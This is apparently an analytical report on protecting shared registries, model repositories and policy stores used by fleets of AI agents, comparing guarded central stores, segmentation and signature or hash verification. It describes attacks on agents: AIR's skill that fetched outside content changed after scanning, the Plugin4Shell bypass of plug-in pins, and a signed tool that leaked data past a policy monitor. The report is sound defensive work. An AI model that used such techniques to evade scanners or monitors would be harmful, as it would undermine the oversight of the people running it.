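Attackers have already exploited central control of ordinary computers. After an attack on the medical technology firm Stryker on 11 March 2026, CISA (2026) warned that attackers were targeting the systems that companies use to manage employees' devices. According to a BleepingComputer report reposted by Fixed Intel, the hackers claim to have wiped nearly 80,000 devices with the management system's own wipe command.

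Defenders of central stores argue that no single person should be able to loosen the shared rules. In Goujon's design, one employee drafts a policy and two others must sign it before it can give agents more freedom. Either signer can tighten a policy alone, with immediate effect. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what agents do, likewise treats any change that weakens protection as a proposal until a second approved person accepts it. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which covers access to industrial networks, adds a check that compares the policy file's hash with that of a known good version and raises an alert if they differ.

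At the refund company, an intruder with one administrator's login could then propose a $50,000 limit but couldn't put it into force. Suppose each of two approvers has a 2% chance of losing control of their login in a given year. If these events were independent, the chance of losing both logins would be 0.04%, a fiftieth of the risk with one approver. But colleagues often use the same login system and receive the same phishing emails. If an attack that catches one approver has a 25% chance of catching the other, the chance of losing both is 0.5%, which is still a quarter of the risk with one approver.

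The rule also fails if an intruder can create new approvers. At Stryker, the hackers reportedly took over one administrator account and used it to create another with the highest level of access. CISA therefore advises combining approval by several administrators with minimal permissions for each role and phishing-resistant logins (reproduced in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening After Cyberattack Against US Organization*). At the refund company, nobody who can approve a refund limit would also be able to create administrator accounts.

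Another safeguard is an append-only log, which people can add to but not edit. NovaFabric links its audit entries in a chain of hashes, so a later change to one entry breaks the chain. Goujon gives the key that seals the log and the key that seals policies to different holders, so no single holder can authorise an action and then erase the evidence. A log wouldn't stop ten $50,000 refunds from going out within minutes, but it would speed up the repair by showing who approved the new limit and which version came before it.

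Central services can also fail closed, meaning they refuse any action they can't check. The AOS design, Tallam's and NovaFabric all do this in some form. This prevents an overloaded policy service from letting everything through, but it doesn't protect against an altered limit. Failing closed also lets an outage of the rule base stop refunds across the fleet. Goujon limits the disruption by issuing short-lived permissions in advance for low-risk actions, but payments would still have to wait. His rule that one person can tighten a policy creates a similar risk, because a single stolen login could halt all refunds.

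These safeguards answer most of the objection when an intruder has one stolen login, but other attacks get past them. Goujon concedes that two approvers can't protect the system if an intruder takes over the policy engine, because the engine makes the final decision. He also finds no strong defence against an insider who helps sign a malicious policy, and he leaves open how a company should protect its signing keys.

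Honest approvers can make mistakes as well. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), which proposes a system for enforcing policy outside the agent, points out that enforcement can't correct a valid rule that sets the wrong limit. Software can detect a badly written rule, but it can't check whether the rule matches what the company intended. Two careful people might catch a limit of $50,000 because the number looks wrong. They are much less likely to catch a poisoned model, because they can't read its weights.

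If a bad change gets through, the safeguards do little to limit how many agents it affects. In Goujon's design, a change affects only the agents within a policy's scope, so a company could limit the damage by narrowing those scopes.

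## The case for separation: segments and per-agent copies

Narrowing the scope of each policy limits how many agents a bad change affects, but an intruder who controls the rule base can widen the scope again. Advocates of separation therefore want to divide the store itself. The refund company could give each group of 100 agents its own registry, model repository and rule base, with separate administrator logins. An intruder who took over one group's stores would then have to start again to reach the other 900 agents.

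Segmentation limits how far a compromise spreads even when nobody notices the attack. Approval rules, hash checks and logs protect a central store only if they work during an attack, and they do little against a malicious insider or a poisoned model. If all of these controls fail, the boundary around a segment can still protect the rest of the fleet.

### Isolation inside agent systems

In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks as different as prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory often share a cause: something crosses a boundary and gains more influence than it should have. They surveyed research on agent security up to June 2026 and sorted attacks by the boundary where isolation first broke down. Their five boundaries lie between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and execution, one agent and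 another, and the whole system and its environment.

In their definition, each boundary has a contract that sets how far the system trusts incoming material, what authority that material has, which capabilities it can use and which stored information it can change. Material can cross a boundary harmlessly, and isolation fails only when it exceeds the contract. A tool description stays within its contract if it tells the refund agent which inputs to supply, but exceeds it if it steers payments to a particular account. Isolation then fails at the boundary between agent and tool, and the payment that follows counts as propagation.

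Jing and colleagues conclude that network structure, routing rules and shared memory determine how fast a compromise spreads in a multi-agent system and how hard it is to contain. They suggest that dividing memory, separating privileges and monitoring the connections between agents may stay effective longer than filtering for malicious prompts. This is plausible, because an attacker can reword a prompt until it passes a filter, but rewording it doesn't give an agent access to memory it has no permission to read.

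The survey supports separate registries only indirectly. It contains no new experiments, and most of the work it covers concerns boundaries inside a workflow, such as the one between a tool's output and the agent's instructions. An agent could keep all of those boundaries intact and still load a poisoned model from a repository it shares with 999 other agents. Jing and colleagues put poisoned training data under the boundary between user and agent, a category that fits poorly with a repository serving a whole fleet. They also find that research on isolation between agents is less systematic than research on attacks by users.

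IsolateGPT isolates third-party apps inside an agent system by confining them to interfaces with set permissions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that this added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested. Separate stores for each group of agents bring different kinds of overhead, with which cloud companies have more experience.

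### Cells in cloud computing

Amazon's cloud teams have divided their services into cells for more than a decade. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) defines a cell as a complete instance of a service that handles a share of its customers. The design is based on a ship's hull, where watertight bulkheads confine a leak to one compartment. If ten cells share the work equally and one fails, 90% of requests are unaffected.

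A simple router uses a partition key, such as the customer's number, to send each request to the right cell. A control plane creates, updates and removes cells. Ideally the cells share no databases and make no calls to one another, and AWS encourages a separate cloud account for each. It warns that dependencies between cells can quickly cancel the benefit. For instance, if ten groups of refund agents had separate registries but shared one payment key, theft of that key would still affect all ten groups.

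A service that runs on 30 machines can often group them into cells without adding more. But AWS lists drawbacks, including a more complex design, higher infrastructure costs and the need for special tools to operate many replicas. A failure in a smaller cell affects fewer customers (1% with 100 cells, 10% with ten), and smaller cells are easier to test at full load. Larger cells waste less capacity and leave fewer copies to manage. AWS recommends the design for services that can't tolerate an interruption of all their customers at once, not for every workload.

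AWS built cells to contain overloads, faulty releases and requests that crash whatever processes them, not intruders who try to move from one cell to another. Such an intruder could target the router and control plane, which all the cells share. AWS calls the router a single point of failure and wants it to do as little as possible. It is also a security risk, because an intruder who controlled it could send every customer to a cell the intruder had already taken over.

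The control plane is more dangerous because it can update every cell. AWS advises designing cells to keep working when the control plane goes down. This protects against an outage, but a compromised control plane keeps running and can deliver bad content to all ten cells.

*A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (2021) does include an attacker, who can break into only a limited number of segments. It searches for the best way to divide a power grid's computer network against that attacker. In two simulated examples, dividing the network cut the power lost in the worst-case attack by 28.6% and 55.7%. The model counts each segment as a separate break-in. At the refund company, a stolen password or software flaw that opened all ten segments would let an intruder reach them all with one break-in.

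### One store or ten

Suppose all 1,000 refund agents depend on one store, which has a 2% chance of being compromised each year. Now suppose instead that the agents are split into ten segments of 100, each with its own store, and that compromising one store doesn't make compromising another more likely. The table counts every agent that depends on a compromised store as lost, so it measures exposure, not actual theft.

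| | One store at 2% | Ten stores at 2% each | Ten stores at 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected agents lost per year | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Chance of at least one compromise | 2% | 18.3% | 40.1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 agents | 2% | about 10⁻¹⁷ | about 10⁻¹³ |

With one store, the expected loss is 2% of 1,000 agents, or 20 agents. With ten stores at the same risk, it is 10 × 2% × 100, which is also 20. The chance that all ten stores escape compromise for the year is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, which leaves an 18.3% chance of at least one compromise. The company would lose the whole fleet only if every store were compromised in the same year, and the probability of that is 0.02¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷.

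So separation at equal risk replaces a rare disaster with more frequent small losses, without reducing the average loss. In a given year, the company has a 16.7% chance of losing exactly one segment, a 1.5% chance of losing two, and less than a 0.1% chance of losing three or more.

The figure of 10⁻¹⁷ holds only if the ten stores are compromised independently of one another. If they all shared one weakness, and an intruder had a 0.1% chance of exploiting it in a given year, the chance of losing all ten that year would be about 0.1%.

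A company may guard ten small stores less carefully than one large one, so the column with a 5% risk assumes weaker protection. The expected loss rises to 50 agents, and at least one store is compromised in two years out of five, but losing every agent remains extremely unlikely.

AWS makes the same calculation for outages, where a service with *n* cells has *n* times as many failures, each with 1/*n* of the impact. It argues that cells are still better overall because engineers can test a small cell thoroughly and repair it quickly. The argument applies only partly to compromises. A small rule base may attract fewer attacks, but it is no harder to break into than a large one.

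### When separation pays

Whether a company should accept more frequent small losses depends on how much worse a total loss would be. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a single store is compromised and *T* the cost of losing the whole fleet at once. Let *q* be the yearly chance that a given segment's store is compromised and *S* the total cost of losing every segment in separate incidents, years apart. The expected yearly cost is *p* × *T* with a single store and about *q* × *S* with segments. Separation has the lower expected cost when *T*/*S* is greater than *q*/*p*.

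If the segments are as well guarded as the single store, *q* equals *p*, and separation lowers the expected loss whenever a total loss is worse than the sum of the partial ones. If each segment has a 5% risk and the single store 2%, a total loss has to be more than 2.5 times as bad as that sum. If the refund company would lose $50,000 with each segment, so that *S* is $500,000, losing everything at once would have to cost more than $1.25 million.

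If one of ten segments fails, the company can shut it down and move its customers to the other nine, but if the whole fleet fails, refunds stop. A company with $300,000 in reserve could absorb the loss from one segment, but a $500,000 loss across the fleet would bankrupt it. A bank might also suspend the company's payments if every agent went wrong on the same morning.

The extra stores also cost money to run. If a total loss would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year with the single store and $25,000 with the ten weaker segments. Separation saves $75,000 a year, which wouldn't pay for one of the specialists in Goujon's illustrative budget, at €135,000 each. So a company of this size should divide its fleet only if the segments need almost no extra staff or if it can't survive a total loss. For a hospital group or a payment network, a total loss could cost billions, and the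 extra staff would cost little by comparison.

For some harms, a single compromise does nearly all the damage. If each of the ten stores held the full customer list, a thief would need to break into only one, and the chance of at least one break-in would rise from 2% with a single shared store to 18.3%. Separation makes secrets like this list less safe unless the company also divides the data, so that each segment holds only its own customers' records.

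### Healthy segments as a comparison

The average loss may also fall because small thefts stand out against healthy segments, an effect the table leaves out. With one store, an intruder could take an extra $200 a day through every agent, and the company might attribute the increase to a busy week.

Suppose the same intruder controls one segment of 100 agents. Individual agents vary with a standard deviation of $400, but the average of 100 agents has a standard error of only about $40. An increase of $200 per agent puts the segment's average nearly five standard errors above that of the other nine. A busy week would raise all ten segments together, so it can't explain the gap. The intruder takes $20,000 a day instead of $200,000 and is much more likely to get caught.

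This works best if the company assigns customers to segments at random. If one segment served business customers and another served students, their refunds would differ anyway, and the company would have to compare each segment with its own past refunds.

### Shuffle sharding

A segment that relies on a single store stops working when the store does, so designers often give it two replicas. Eight replicas can be split into four fixed pairs, each serving a quarter of the agents. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes a better arrangement, in which pairs may overlap. One customer might use replicas 1 and 4 and another replicas 1 and 8. Overlapping allows 28 different pairs instead of four.

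If one customer sends requests that crash both of its replicas, any customer with a different pair still has at least one that works. Only customers with the same pair lose service, which is 1 in 28 customers instead of 1 in 4. Amazon's domain-name service, Route 53, uses 2,048 virtual servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. About 730 billion combinations of four servers are possible, and no two domains share more than two servers.

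*Shuffle Sharding*, an older AWS post by the same engineer, gives 56 pairs because it counts each pair in both orders. It also puts the reduced impact for groups of four out of eight at 1 in 1,680, but there are only 70 such groups.

Both posts assume that a customer whose request fails will try its other replica. This works well in an outage but poorly in a compromise, because a compromised replica still answers. Each replica belongs to seven of the 28 pairs, so one compromised replica serves 25% of agents. If those 250 agents accept whichever answer comes first, most will eventually load something from it.

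A safer rule is to load a component only if both replicas supply the same content. Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos (2023), in *Artemis*, built such a check for software packages, which rejects a package if its hash differs between two repositories. Under this rule, one bad replica can't mislead any agent, but the 250 agents that use it can't load anything new. Two bad replicas mislead only the agents that rely on exactly those two, about 36 agents (1 in 28).

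The comparison below assumes that agents require agreement and that the intruder chooses which replicas to attack in order to capture as many agents as possible.

| Compromised replicas | Four fixed pairs | 28 overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% captured, 25% blocked | 0% captured, 25% blocked |
| 2 | 25% captured, 0% blocked | 3.6% captured, 42.9% blocked |
| 4 | 50% captured, 0% blocked | 21.4% captured, 57.1% blocked |

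Overlapping pairs turn much of the compromise into an outage. This is usually better for the refund company because an outage is easier to notice, but an intruder who only wants to cause disruption would prefer overlapping pairs.

Shuffling's advantage depends on the intruder being able to choose which replicas to compromise. If two replicas were compromised at random, the chance that they formed a fixed pair would be 1 in 7, and the average share of agents captured would be a seventh of 25%, or 3.6%, the same as with shuffling. Shuffling guarantees that share, whereas with fixed pairs the company loses either no agents or a quarter of them.

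The agreement rule also lowers the average loss, with either kind of pair. If each replica has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that both of an agent's replicas are compromised is 0.04%. The expected loss is 0.4 agents out of 1,000, compared with 20 for a single store or for ten segments. But about 39 agents on average lose access to new components because one of their replicas is compromised.

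All of this requires the replicas to get their contents independently. If all eight copy from the same upstream every hour, a malicious release reaches every replica, both members of every pair agree on it, and the intruder captures the entire fleet. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on the security of multi-agent systems, similarly warns that agents can agree strongly even when their evidence is compromised or comes from a common source. Keeping the replicas independent takes a lot of work, because separate people or systems have to obtain and check each release. Without that work, eight replicas protect the company mainly from broken machines.

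### A copy for every agent

Giving each agent its own copy is the fullest form of separation. A compromise of one copy reaches one agent, or 0.1% of the fleet. But at a 2% yearly risk per copy, the company should expect about 20 compromises a year, or one every two or three weeks, and the chance of a year without any is about two in a billion.

Storage is a small part of the cost. A refund tool and a policy file take up a few megabytes at most. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision (two bytes per parameter), so 1,000 copies take up about 140 terabytes. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, the company would pay about $2,800 a month to store them.

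Running a separate model for each of 1,000 agents would take at least 2,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do a model's calculations. A running model has to hold its weights in the chips' memory, and at 80 GB per chip, each copy needs at least two. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, 2,000 chips would cost about $35 million a year. Most agents spend most of their time waiting for customers or tools, so perhaps ten running instances could serve all 1,000, at about $350,000 a year. Ten segments with one instance each would use the same 20 chips, although a busy segment couldn't use a quiet one's spare capacity.

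Copying a file and running a separate instance protect against different attacks. A separate file protects an agent from changes an intruder makes to the repository after the copy, while a separate instance protects it from tampering with a running server. If the company stored 1,000 files but ran only ten instances, at least 990 of the files would go unused. If it ran 1,000 instances that all loaded their weights from one file, it would pay $35 million a year, and if that file were poisoned, every instance would still load the poisoned model at the next restart.

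Companies that want many specialised models usually train a LoRA adapter for each one, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a shared base model for one task. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that memory then holds one base model plus *N* small adapters, instead of *N* full models. With a 140 GB base model and adapters of half a gigabyte each, 1,000 specialised refund agents would need 640 GB instead of 140,000 GB. The saving shrinks when one server isn't enough, because each extra serving instance duplicates the base weights (*InfiniLoRA*, 2026).

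When each agent has its own adapter on a shared base model, a bad adapter affects only that agent, but a bad base model affects all of them. Agents on one server may also share a cache of earlier calculations. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes deployments with thousands of adapters on one base model. It reports that researchers have shown that caches shared between users can leak their prompts. Separate instances with their own caches would prevent such a leak, but separate files alone wouldn't.

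For tools and rules, the main drawback of private copies is maintenance. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a copy of the refund rules, each change fails to install on 1% of the copies, and nobody goes back to fix them. Ten agents miss the first change, and after 12 changes about 114 have missed at least one. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI in healthcare, treats this problem, known as configuration drift, as one of six domains of risk, alongside exposed credentials and access to patient data. Moore and colleagues describe a company that keeps its own copy of a software package and stops maintaining it, so the copy doesn't get the fix when the original's developers repair a vulnerability. With 1,000 copies, the delay before the last one is patched can be long.

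Private copies also increase the number of keys. If each copy needs an administrator's login, a signing key and a payment key, the company has 3,000 secrets to manage. Replacing each one every three months means about 33 replacements a day. No company would do this by hand, so it would write software to manage the keys and update the copies. An intruder who takes over that software can change all 1,000 agents, which the copies were supposed to prevent. AWS's *Agent deployment models* advises providers to manage and deploy dedicated and shared agents from one place, even for customers whose agents are fully separate.

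For most fleets, ten or so segments seem more sensible than 1,000 copies. Dividing a store shared by 1,000 agents into ten segments reduces the number of agents one compromised store can affect from 1,000 to 100. Moving from ten segments to 1,000 copies protects at most another 99 agents per compromise and requires a hundred times as many stores. Per-agent copies still make sense for small items that rarely change, such as a fixed refund ceiling in each agent's payment account.

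### Separate tenants with a central hub

Google Cloud publishes a design for companies whose business units want their own agents on a common platform. Each unit is a tenant and keeps its agents and data in its own cloud project. A retailer's electronics and home goods divisions, for example, would each have a customer-service agent that can read only its own division's policies and records. An access boundary attached to the agent's identity keeps the agent out of other tenants' data, even if an intruder takes it over.

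A central governance and security hub manages permissions, logging and monitoring for all tenants. Users' requests arrive through a shared routing hub, which filters out known attacks and looks up the right tenant in a registry. Google's reason for central governance resembles the sprawl argument for registries.

The company can decide separately how much else to share. Google recommends that each tenant run its own tool server for sensitive or regulated data and use a shared server for common systems such as expenses and human resources. A tenant's own server needs no complicated identity checks because only that tenant can reach it, but every extra server adds work. A single team runs the shared server, which must check on whose behalf each request is made.

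A company can similarly give each tenant a dedicated model endpoint (the address at which agents reach a model) with its own usage quota. A shared endpoint in the hub costs less, but one tenant could use up everyone's capacity unless the company sets limits. Dedicated endpoints separate capacity but not necessarily the model, since two tenants can still run the same version of Google's Gemini model.

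In this design, a poisoned tool reaches one business unit if it is local and every unit that uses it if it is shared. An intruder with administrative control of the routing hub could rewrite the permissions that keep the tenants apart. Google inspects prompts and responses both in the hub and inside each tenant, and suggests filtering only in the hub as a way to save money. If a company did that, one bad setting in the hub would leave all its agents unfiltered.

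AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes a sample system for clinics and hospitals that divides shared from separate components differently. Basic and premium customers have separate agents, models and document stores, and each agent session runs in its own small virtual machine. Temporary credentials restrict an agent to one clinic's records. But both groups share a single policy engine, which enforces rules such as letting basic customers look up patients only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. An intruder who controlled that engine could change the rules for every clinic and hospital, so the engine needs the same two-person approval and separate administrators as any other central rule base.

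## The case for sharing but verifying

If each agent checks what it receives, a fleet can keep a single source without trusting it. An intruder who took over the registry could withhold the refund tool but couldn't get agents to accept a different one in its place. People who hold this third position therefore disagree with both those who want to guard a store and those who want to divide it, who assume that whoever controls a store controls the agents that load from it.

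Suppose an outside publisher makes the refund company's payment tool. The publisher logs in to a public registry and uploads a new release, the company's own registry copies it, and 1,000 agents load it. Three thieves want to replace what those agents load. A server thief controls the public registry's machines, a key thief has copied one of the publisher's signing keys, and an account thief has the publisher's registry password.

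### Hashes and pins

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype registry that stores each agent's manifest, a machine-readable account of the agent's abilities and permissions, under a hash of the manifest's contents. Changing even one character of the manifest changes the hash, so anyone who downloads it can check for alterations by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the registry's record.

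Comparing a file's hash with the recorded one exposes a damaged download or a tampered mirror. It doesn't stop an attacker who controls the server and can replace both the file and the recorded hash, so the agents need to get the correct hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

Pinning does this. The company's staff review the release, write its hash into the company's own settings and have every agent refuse anything else. None of the three thieves can then change what the agents run. But the pin only shows that the agents load the file the staff reviewed. If the reviewers missed a problem, the pin keeps it in place. The agents also get no security fixes until somebody reviews a newer release. A central list of pins for 1,000 agents is itself a shared component, so it needs the same two-person approval as the refund limit.

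Many add-ons are not pinned to a fixed version or content hash. Red Hat (2026) describes plug-ins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose updates have neither. One malicious change to such a plug-in reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

Other components have no fixed file to pin. If the refund tool runs on a remote server, the company can pin the tool's description but never sees the code behind it. Shared memory changes with every task, so its hash would be out of date within minutes.

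### Publisher signatures

A signature lets agents accept new releases without a new pin for each one. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives users the matching public key. It signs the hash of each release with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key signed exactly this file.

This stops the server thief, who can't sign a substitute, but not the key thief, who only needs a way to deliver the file. Whether it stops the account thief depends on where the publisher keeps the key. If the key is on a separate device, a stolen password isn't enough. Some systems replace long-lived keys with a login to an identity provider, as *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes for skills. The publisher then has no key to lose, but anyone who takes over the login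 can sign.

NVIDIA already signs the agent skills it publishes. According to NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, each signature covers the whole skill directory, including scripts and reference files, and strict verification should fail if anyone adds a file later. To check a signature, users need NVIDIA's root certificate, which the instructions say to download from the company's skills repository on GitHub. Someone who took over that repository could replace both the skills and the certificate. A new user would have no way to tell, but a user who had saved the original certificate would see the signatures fail.

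A model repository can use signatures too. NVIDIA signs models just before adding them to its NGC catalogue, so that users can check them wherever they load them. This check can detect later changes to the weights, but not a backdoor from training, which is already in the file when NVIDIA signs it.

Signatures can also enforce two-person approval of the refund limit. If the software in front of the payment tool accepts only policy files that both approvers have signed, an intruder on the rule base's server can't raise the limit without also taking over that software.

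### Separated keys and thresholds

The Update Framework (TUF), begun in 2009, is a design for distributing software updates that limits the damage from a stolen key. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. *PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014) describes what a thief could do with each role's keys in a version of TUF for PyPI, the main repository of Python packages.

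| Role | What it signs | Where the keys are | What a thief can do with them alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that the other roles may use | Offline | Replace every other key and serve malicious files |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of approved files | Offline | Nothing, without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | On the server | Nothing, without the timestamp key |
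| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | On the server | Hide new releases until the old signatures expire |

An agent's loader comes with the root public keys installed. It downloads the timestamp file, which identifies the current snapshot. The snapshot identifies the current list of approved files, which gives the refund tool's hash and size. The loader accepts the tool only if every signature is valid, nothing has expired and no version number has decreased.

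The checks on expiry and version numbers guard against attacks that ordinary signatures don't prevent. An attacker who has taken over the server can't sign a new release, but could offer the agents an old one with a known flaw, because its signature is still valid. The Update Framework's *Security* calls this a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the same old files so that users never learn of an update.

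Each role can also require several signatures. Suppose a release needs two of the publisher's three keys, and each key has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that a thief gets enough keys that year is about 0.12%, compared with 2% if the release needed only a single key and the publisher had only one. The chance is higher if one attack can steal two keys.

Python's two proposals differ in where they keep the keys that sign packages. *PEP 458* keeps them on PyPI's own infrastructure so that new releases are available at once. An attacker gains nothing by taking over a mirror, but one who breaks into the main server can sign malicious packages until administrators use the offline root key to replace the stolen keys. For users who already have the basic files, the extra data adds an estimated 5–9% to an average download.

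*PEP 480* adds the developers' own signatures, so an attacker who compromises the server would also need a developer's key. It has been a draft since 2014. Kuppusamy and colleagues expect developers to ignore signing if they have to sign by hand, and they point out that one unsigned dependency cancels the benefit of signing everything else.

Their analysis also understates how useful a stolen developer key is. The key achieves nothing on its own, because the snapshot and timestamp roles must also sign, but the server adds those signatures automatically, every minute or so, to any valid uploads it has received. A thief with a developer's key and upload password could therefore release a malicious version within minutes without breaking into the server. Requiring two developers' keys for each release would prevent this, but the proposal's default is one.

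A member of Python's security response team raised a more basic objection in an online discussion of *PEP 458*. As far as this person knew, nobody had ever corrupted PyPI's stores in a way that TUF would detect, whereas people uploaded malicious packages every day that were legitimate according to the metadata. Many organisations were setting up private mirrors of packages they had chosen themselves. The objection is a good reason not to rely on TUF alone, but a weaker reason to do without it, since a server break-in could be rare and still affect every package in the store.

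### Public logs

A transparency log is an append-only list of releases that anyone can read. Agents accept a release only if it comes with proof that the log contains it. The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so a proof for a log with a million entries takes only about 20 hashes.

Suppose the key thief signs a malicious refund tool and offers it only to the refund company. A log would force the thief to list the release publicly, where the real publisher, who might otherwise never learn that it exists, can see it. The log's operator could still show different lists to different people, so outsiders need to compare copies. Kuppusamy and colleagues suggest something similar for PyPI, which could post the hash of each snapshot on social media so that nobody could change the snapshot unnoticed later.

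The log exposes all three thieves but doesn't stop them. If the publisher checks the log once a day and the agents load new releases within an hour, all 1,000 will have the malicious tool before anyone looks. The publisher also can't tell from the log whether a familiar-looking release contains code that an insider slipped in.

Public logs for agent skills were still a proposal in March 2026, when *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* listed them as future work. AgentHub has an append-only record of when each agent version became active, deprecated or revoked, but the registry keeps that record itself. Pautsch and colleagues also call for public logs. They have tested how well their prototype finds suitable agents, but have only planned its security tests.

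### Registries that compare hashes

Agents that identify a tool by its hash can get it from any registry that has it. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compare five registry designs, including the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, which works this way. A search for an ability, such as paying refunds, returns the hashes of matching entries. A second lookup finds which registries hold each entry. The directory treats all copies with the same hash as interchangeable, and signatures show who produced the entry.

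If an attacker alters the refund tool in one registry, the file no longer matches the hash that agents expect, and they can get the、correct file from another registry. An agent that knows the correct hash needs only one unaltered copy. Checking hashes is therefore better than requiring two replicas to agree, which left a quarter of the refund agents unable to load anything new when one of eight replicas was compromised.

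The search is a weaker point. A thief who can influence the results could offer agents the hash of a different tool, with a valid signature from the thief's own company. The tool they download would match that hash. To prevent this, the refund company has to require a signature from a publisher on its own list.

NANDA, another of the five designs, tries to connect different organisations' registries in a "quilt" (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DNS*). A small central index holds signed records of at most 120 bytes each, which point to longer descriptions of agents called AgentFacts. An outside issuer signs the AgentFacts, so an attacker who controls the machine hosting them can't invent new abilities for an agent. The attacker could replay an older signed version, but credentials that last less than five minutes limit how long this works. A company can also have the index redirect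 visitors to its own agent store, and their safety then depends on that store's checks.

Both papers describe designs rather than tests against attackers. Five people worked on both, so the comparison isn't an independent assessment of NANDA.

*InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for connecting agents, goes further and checks each skill and tool when one agent discovers another. Each skill or tool is a signed credential tied to a particular agent's identity. The protocol is meant to prevent incidents like ClawHavoc, in which attackers published malicious skills on the public store ClawHub. But an attacker with a valid identity can also sign a malicious skill, so the check helps only if agents are selective about whose signatures they accept.

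The table shows how each check affects an attempt to deliver a malicious new release. It assumes that the key thief has found a way to upload a file.

| Check | Server thief | Key thief | Account thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash pinned by the company | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Publisher's signature | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped if the login can't create signatures |
| TUF, with two publisher keys required | Can only withhold or mix releases for a time | Stopped | Stopped if the login can't add keys |
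| Public log | Exposed if someone is watching | Exposed if someone is watching | Exposed if someone is watching |
| Matching hashes across registries | Stopped if agents know the right hash | Not stopped | Not stopped |

These checks can reduce the average loss, whereas splitting a store into segments that each carry the same risk of compromise does not. Suppose the registry has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and the publisher has a separate 1% chance of releasing something malicious because of an insider or a complete takeover. Without any checks, the expected loss is about 30 agents a year. If signatures stop every attack by someone who breaks into the registry, it falls to 10. That would still leave a 1% chance each year of losing all 1,000 agents at once, and splitting the store into ten segments wouldn't remove this risk if they all accepted the same publisher's releases.

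### Signed tools that leak data

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains that TUF and related systems can prove that a file came from a particular source and build process and wasn't altered on the way, but can't prove anything about what the file does. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the same point about whole agents: documenting an agent's origins can't establish that it acts as its owner intends.

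*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a validly signed tool that read documents as advertised but also leaked confidential data to a destination the security policy allowed. The tool ran under MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's software for restricting which files and destinations a tool can reach. The software missed the leak in every trial, although it blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted destination in the same run.

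Their remedy is to run each call in disposable copies of the tool, each of which receives only the data that its destination may have. Aun and colleagues detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this system, while the alternatives they tested leaked in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. Calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, a delay few customers would notice.

The system deals only with leaks. A signed refund tool that paid the wrong account would be sending a harmful command to a permitted destination. Aun and colleagues leave that case out of scope, so the company would still need its $500 limit.

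According to its documentation, NVIDIA also scans a skill for unsafe content and separately evaluates whether it is useful before signing it. The signature then lets users confirm that they have the skill NVIDIA reviewed. This division is sensible, but how much the signature tells users about a skill depends on the quality of that review.

### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, the security firm AIR reported that it had got a fake skill past every scanner it tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the firm put the skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. The skill itself contained nothing malicious, but it directed agents to outside content, which AIR changed after the scans. The new content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

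Pinning or signing the skill would not have revealed the change, because the skill's own files stayed the same. A company can close this gap by copying the linked content into the skill before review, so that the hash covers it, or by blocking skills from fetching instructions while they run. Both make skills less convenient to update, because every change to the content needs a new release.

AIR, which sells products that address this kind of attack, says that by its own count the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. AIR later said it "seized control" of the agents, but this refers to what it could have done with them, since the test collected only email addresses.

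### Plugin4Shell

AIR also found that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI didn't enforce plug-in pins (*Plugin4Shell*, September 2026). A marketplace could pin a plug-in to one reviewed version, and the agents would request that version but never check that they had received it. Anyone who controlled the plug-in's code repository could therefore make an agent install something else while the pin still appeared to hold.

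An attacker who steals a publisher's account can often get into its repository too. Separately, AIR reports that 925 skills in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents by its own count. Pinning was meant to protect agents from such hijacks.

After downloading a plug-in, the agent should check which version it has and stop if that doesn't match the pinned one. The Next Web's *A single git trick beat the safety lock* (2026) describes this fix as one line of code. But every agent needs it. AIR notes that a marketplace can block some forms of the attack but can't fully prevent it, because the failed check is inside the agent.

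Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages in late September:

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

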